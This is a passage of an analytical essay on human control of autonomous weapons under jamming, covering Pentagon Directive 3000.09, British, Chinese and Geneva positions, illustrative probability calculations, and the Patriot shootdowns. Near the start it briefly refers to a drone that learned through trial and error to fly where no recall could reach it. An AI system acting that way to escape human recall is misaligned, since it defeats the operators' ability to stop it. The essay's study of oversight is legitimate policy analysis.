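The manual also does not set a required number of successful aborts. To have 95% confidence that an abort fails less than once in 100 attempts, a team would need 299 successes in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For one failure in 1,000, it would need almost 3,000. The team could do much of this testing in simulation, but a simulation might not reveal a fault like the one in Golden Horde, where the bombs' new guidance commands never reached the navigation system.

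The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a score, until suitable test procedures mature. The drone that learned to fly behind a ridge, where no recall could reach it, would use this kind of learning. Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic testing, but the testers would have to work out the method themselves.

### The 2026 rewrite

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public yet. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports the order alongside a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which implied that the Pentagon would reassess earlier restraints.

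Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected a week after the memorandum. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) describes the 2023 directive as ensuring that weapons have geographic limits and "allow for termination". This somewhat overstates the directive, whose requirements depend heavily on a weapon's category. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also warned that an enemy could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident that would lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. He asked for answers by 26 June.

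The directive provides a way to approve weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Its text therefore does not support a defence official's claim, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy in 2023, described it more accurately when he told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

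The most useful change for dealing with jamming would be to restore the 2012 sentence and extend it to munitions. A revised directive could also require designers to state what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator, even if it is designed to continue.

### Britain and China

Britain's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set before the weapon is used. A drone that carries on after losing its link could therefore comply if the limits on its area, duration and targets were tight enough. The policy does not specify how tight they must be, which leaves much of that judgement to the commander and legal adviser for each operation.

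In a 2022 paper for the talks in Geneva, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five characteristics that define them, one of which is that the weapon cannot be terminated once started. The other four are that it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, kills indiscriminately, and evolves through learning beyond what humans expect.

A weapon apparently has to meet all five conditions to be banned. A drone with its receiver switched off meets the condition about termination, but it would fall outside the ban if its software does not learn during use. A jammed drone might not even meet the termination condition, because its operator could stop it if the jamming ended. The proposal would therefore prohibit very few of the weapons that armies are likely to build.

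### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty framework that also contains the time limits for scattered mines. The Convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". That wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text.

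The experts had already found some common ground in their 2023 report, which called on states to limit, where necessary, a weapon's targets and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. These limits suit a jammed environment because a drone can apply them without a communications link. An area limit, however, still depends on accurate navigation.

The group's mandate was to report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in 2026. Any elements the members agreed on would give negotiators a common starting point. But unless states turned them into a binding treaty, each state's existing obligations under the law of war and its other treaties would not change.

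States have long disagreed over whether a new agreement on autonomous weapons should be binding. According to Human Rights Watch, more than 70 countries considered a new treaty necessary and urgent in early 2023. Many of them want to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate the rest. The ICRC supports a similar approach and would also ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and organisations are calling for regulation or a ban.

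The United States has argued for voluntary commitments instead. Its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support, and in 2023 it launched a non-binding declaration on military AI. Governments that endorse the declaration agree that safeguards are needed, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

Russia maintains that existing law is sufficient and opposes a binding instrument, but in a 2022 working paper it listed prompt human intervention and deactivation among the possible means of control, along with limits on time and area. It wanted each state to choose its own methods. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against.

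Russia, the United States and the ICRC have all endorsed some ability to deactivate a weapon. They can agree on this partly because it doesn't specify what must happen under jamming. A state could provide that ability with a radio and a trained operator, and still build a drone that continues its attack when the radio fails. A stricter rule would require the attack to end when the operator can no longer intervene. Inspectors could test for this by cutting the link on a sample drone, which is easier than checking whether operators pay attention in combat. However, a later software update could change how the drone responds to a lost link.

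States that want a binding rule could negotiate one outside the convention, as supporters of the ban on cluster munitions did in 2008. That would remove the veto, but Russia and the United States, which have not joined the cluster-munition treaty, would probably not join this one either.

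## Whether conditions set in advance can replace a human who can intervene

A rule that ends an attack when the operator can no longer intervene makes sense only if live intervention is worth protecting. Some lawyers, officers and philosophers doubt that it is. They argue that people can exercise the necessary judgement before launch by limiting where, when and what a drone may attack, and that the drone can then complete the attack without them.

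### The case for limits set before launch

Armies have long used weapons that nobody can call back, such as artillery shells and fire-and-forget missiles. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* concludes that the law does not currently require human judgement in selecting and attacking targets. Article 57 separately imposes a duty to cancel an attack, but on most readings this duty binds only people able to act.

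Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues on philosophical grounds that a commander who limits a drone's area, duration and targets controls it even when nobody can reach it. He compares an autonomous weapon to a smart thermostat that someone can set only in the morning. The thermostat adjusts the heating all day without further input, but the office temperature is still that person's doing. Wood calls such systems "will-extending" because they carry out what a person has decided, and contrasts them with "will-offloading" systems, which decide in the person's place. He assumes that the people using these weapons are trying to obey the law.

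Another practical advantage of limits is that people can write them calmly and have others check them. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a decision made under much worse conditions. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A drone's clock works the same after 20 hours of fighting, and jamming cannot stop it.

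In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that policy should define human judgement across the whole engagement, and urges the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. Deptula goes further in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that these weapons, with suitable control measures, can make the use of force more ethical.

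### The case against

Nobody can list in advance every change that might matter. The drone in the earlier 12-minute flight kept to all its limits and still attacked after a ceasefire. Surrender is another such change. In 2022 Ukraine published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone. They work only if someone is watching the video and can hold fire.

A mistake in the order itself is even harder to guard against. Suppose an analyst realises 10 minutes after launch that the building marked as a command post is a clinic. The drone is in the right area at the right time, approaching the building it was given. Adding more conditions would not help, because the order they are meant to enforce names the wrong target.

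According to Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype*, the retired American general David Petraeus and his co-author Isaac Flanagan want commanders to specify what a system should do even in unanticipated conditions. A commander can do this only by setting a general default, such as holding fire, and the drone still has to detect that something unanticipated has happened.

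Despite his own mistake, Ramos wants a human to keep the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he argues that software can calculate probabilities about the scene but cannot judge it, even with more data and computing power. This argument is less secure than the one from missing information, since recognition software keeps improving. The argument from missing information does not depend on how good the software is, because even a perfect camera cannot detect a ceasefire. A human pilot with a jammed radio would not know about the ceasefire either, so putting a person on board would not be enough.

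The remaining argument is about responsibility. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) write that human control has to make someone accountable and ensure that a moral agent, rather than a machine, makes decisions affecting people's lives. Wood replies that the commander who set the limits is that person. In his thermostat example, an office is too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition because its occupant forgot to change the setting. Wood says the occupant still had control but failed to use it well.

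He is persuasive about who should answer for foreseeable harm. But if the occupant first heard about the illness at noon, they did nothing wrong that morning, and the colleague will still get cold unless someone can change the thermostat then. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) says the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee a weapon's effects. A commander can foresee that a town's streets will fill with people during the day without knowing whether they will fill before the drone strikes.

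### Four differences between shells and drones

ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, discusses whether an autonomous weapon can be compared to an artillery shell in the way a driverless taxi is compared to a human driver. Whether the comparison holds depends on how much time passes between the last human decision and impact, how large the area is, how precisely a human has specified the target, and how fast the scene changes.

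| Weapon | Time since the last human decision | Where it can strike | What it can strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | Usually about a minute | A chosen point, with some scatter | Whatever is there |
| Cruise missile without a data link | Up to an hour or more | Chosen coordinates | Whatever is there |
| Drone locked on to a vehicle | 30 seconds | Wherever the vehicle goes | That vehicle |
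| Drone searching for a type of target | 40 minutes | Anywhere in the approved area | Anything the software matches to the type |

The cruise missile is the best example for people who defend advance limits, because it shows that a long flight alone does not make a weapon unlawful. But its usual targets, such as bunkers and bridges, do not move, and planners can study them for weeks. The US Navy still bought a version of its Tomahawk missile that operators can redirect in flight, which suggests it valued that option.

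A searching drone can fly for a long time, like a cruise missile, but it has no fixed aim point. The commander chooses the search area and describes the target, and the software chooses which object to attack. A shell is worse in one respect, because it will hit an ambulance that has parked at its aim point, while a drone with good recognition software might not.

### Thirty seconds over one vehicle

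Suppose an operator approves an attack on a rocket launcher parked on a farm track, and a jammer cuts the link just as the drone begins its 30-second final run. If events that would justify an abort happen there once an hour on average, the chance of one during the run is about 0.8%.

With a working link, the operator from the earlier example could respond only to changes in the first 10 seconds, so losing the link would lead to one more mistake in about 360 attacks. If the changes are all civilians arriving, the onboard detector from the earlier example could respond to arrivals in the first 25 seconds. It would prevent more mistakes than the operator if it recognised people more than 40% of the time. That may be hard early in the run, when people are tiny in the image, but the operator sees the same image.

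In this case, limits set in advance can reasonably replace live intervention, because a human has just seen the target, the drone can attack nothing else unless its tracking fails, and a human would have little time to intervene.

### Forty minutes over a town

Now the same drone circles a town for 40 minutes, looking for any launcher of that type, and the jammer cuts the link at the start. The camera passes over 500 other vehicles before the drone attacks anything. If the software mistakes one vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is:

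**1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39**

Changes such as a ceasefire, the arrival of the attacker's own troops or a correction to the intelligence would cancel the whole mission. If one of these happens every 10 hours on average, the chance of one within 40 minutes is about 6.4%. With a working link, an operator who learned of the change immediately could act on it at any time except in the last 20 seconds.

| | 30 seconds, one vehicle | 40 minutes, a town |
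|---|---|---|
| Vehicles the software could wrongly select | None, unless tracking fails | 500 |
| Chance of at least one false match | Close to zero | 39% |
| Chance of a change that cancels the mission | 0.08% | 6.4% |
| Share of the time in which an abort could work | 33% | 99% |

All these rates are invented, and the real ones could differ by a factor of ten either way. The last row depends on reaction and turning times, not on these rates, and shows that an operator is most able to intervene in the attack where more can go wrong.

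A commander can make the second attack much more like the first by tightening the limits on the drone's search. If the drone is allowed to search only one military compound for two minutes, and passes over five vehicles that are not launchers, the chance of a false match falls to 0.5% and the chance of a cancelling change to 0.3%. Tight limits can therefore prevent many of the mistaken attacks that people expect an operator to stop. But they also keep the drone from searching the town, which may be why the commander wanted to use it.

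### What a human with a veto achieves

These calculations assume an alert operator who makes the right decision. That assumption failed during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the crew of a Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars and had received no reply to the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

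A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The board also thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed, which might have saved two lives.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even one false alarm per 4,500 sorties would have produced about nine false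 alarms, making about half of all alarms false.

Experiments have found similar problems with trust. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the rest had only their instruments. When the aid did not report a problem, the students using it missed the problem about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

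*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which some participants could adjust an automated recommendation before it took effect. This made people more willing to use the algorithm, but their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. They were also less likely to correct the worst recommendations.

Neither experiment involved weapons or required anyone to stop an attack within seconds, but they are still a reason not to assume that an operator will catch the software's mistakes. Crootof and Kaminski (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call a version of this assumption the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together.

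Operators of newer systems have a further difficulty because the software can do something unexpected that is also correct, so they can no longer treat every surprise as a malfunction. Search (2026) describes this problem in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, drawing on his experience as a test pilot for the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters. He reviewed three draft volumes of operating manuals and says no guidance yet teaches operators to distinguish a correct surprise from a fault. An operator who sees a swarm turn east unexpectedly may need a minute to work out why, and the first drones could strike in that time.

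Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that under realistic conditions supervision turns into rubber-stamping. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* raises the same concern about Ukraine, where there can be more targets than any operator can review. An abort function that nobody can use in time may even do harm by changing who gets the blame. Longo's report on people working with drone swarms, *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system, who may be formally responsible for it but have no practical chance to interrupt it.

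This evidence weakens the case for live intervention, but it doesn't show that advance limits are good enough. Almost any rule looks good beside an abort button that does not work. Suppose the link holds in 60% of attacks and the operator catches 60% of the problems in those. Live intervention then prevents 36% of mistakes. If onboard conditions catch 40%, they do slightly better. Used together, the two would prevent about 62%, provided that they fail independently:

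**1 − 0.64 × 0.60 ≈ 0.62**

A fair comparison would also give the operator a well-designed task. The software could flag that people have appeared near the target and turn the drone away unless the operator confirms the attack. Under the same rule, the Patriot system would not have fired on the jet if its operator had been slow or unsure.

### Control or command?

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the requirement that humans be able to understand, direct and answer for the use of force. According to Wood, Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 coined the term and applied it to "individual attacks". Diplomats in Geneva now prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

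The term "meaningful human control" does not settle whether someone must be able to intervene after launch. Wood argues that some versions, which demand supervision throughout an attack, are disguised bans. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law maintains that the term concerns processes and rules that humans create and govern, and that it never meant direct physical control of a weapon. On this view, limits set before launch could count as control, but a commander would still have to show that they were tight enough for the place and time.

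In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue for replacing the concept of meaningful human control because it assumes machines with little autonomy and humans who micromanage them. They start instead from mission command, in which commanders state their intent and subordinates choose how to achieve it. This suits a jammed drone better than requiring constant supervision, and Corbett's proposal to load drones with key tasks follows similar reasoning.

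Hepworth and colleagues list monitoring the situation and assessing progress as the last of mission command's four functions, but jamming prevents this. They also answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of mission command's principles, including trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative.

Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients record how they want to be treated if they can no longer speak. The analogy is useful because both documents state a decision in advance. However, a drone has to apply its directive alone, without the equivalent of a doctor at the bedside who can see whether the directive fits the situation.

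*Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security, summarises Trabucco's three 2025 articles in *International Law Studies*. She traces human judgement through the work of designers, commanders and operators rather than choosing a single moment of control. Operators guide a weapon, observe it and terminate attacks. She considers these functions essential but warns against relying on them too heavily, partly because of automation bias, fatigue and overload, and says operators may have the least control of the three groups. She argues that the limits a commander sets can matter more than a last-minute intervention.

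Her account explains why a missing abort function is not always decisive. It helps less when something unexpected happens after launch, because designers and commanders have already made their decisions. If the operator is also cut off from the swarm, no one later in the chain can correct those decisions.

Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether* (Real Clear Wire), argues that the preference for a human on the loop is "more than a normative one". There are good practical reasons to agree, since a commander may want to save a drone for a better target, keep it away from friendly troops or stop a local fight from escalating. CSIS, however, calls the tether to the operator the critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. Both can be right, because a link can be valuable and still easy to cut. A drone that uses the link when it is available,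 and has a safe response when it is not, keeps most of the benefit.

### Short attacks and expiring permissions

One compromise would accept advance limits in place of human intervention only for short, narrow attacks on military objects. UNIDIR's *Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022) lists three ways to control an autonomous weapon: its settings, the environment in which people use it, and human interaction during use. When jamming is likely to prevent human interaction, the commander can compensate by tightening the settings and restricting the environment further. Under this compromise, advance limits would be enough for the attack on the farm track but not for the search of the town.

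Commanders already vary autonomy in this way. Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, has four levels of autonomy, and War on the Rocks describes how its commander chooses among them according to the threat and the ship's location. But the crew is on the same ship as the system, so an enemy cannot cut them off from it by jamming a radio link.

In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland proposes a more flexible test, under which people must be able to intervene enough to meet whatever legal obligations they normally bear in an operation. The test avoids an arbitrary time limit, but it is weak if commanders apply it only after the link has failed, because by then the duty to cancel covers only what is still feasible. Commanders should therefore apply it before launch, based on the link they expect to have near the target.

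The second compromise uses the expiring permissions discussed earlier under stop orders. If permission to attack over the town lasted 5 minutes, the longest time between the last human decision and an attack would fall from 40 minutes to 5. The chance of a change in that time that would warrant cancelling the attack would fall from 6.4% to 0.8%. But renewing permission for 40 drones individually would require one renewal every 7.5 seconds, which would encourage approval without proper checks.

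A single renewal for the whole swarm would be manageable if it confirmed only facts common to all the drones. An officer at headquarters can check every few minutes that there is no ceasefire and that friendly troops have not entered the town. That officer cannot confirm who is standing beside each target, so this check would require onboard conditions or a separate operator.

Drones could also have to renew their permission to attack at one point on the route, much as the Air Force's bombers turned back unless they had received the "go" word. A drone that receives confirmation 2 kilometres from its target has 50 seconds left to fly. If events that would justify an abort happen once an hour on average, the chance of one in those 50 seconds is 1.4%. If the drone receives confirmation at 10 kilometres, it has just over four minutes left, and the chance rises to 6.7%.

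The quality of the radio determines which of these a commander can choose. With the ordinary link from the earlier jamming example, the drone would have to get its confirmation more than 8.4 kilometres from the target, whereas 30 dB of processing gain makes a confirmation point at 2 kilometres practical. A better radio therefore shortens the time during which the drone has only the advance limits to rely on, even if the link fails before the drone reaches its target.
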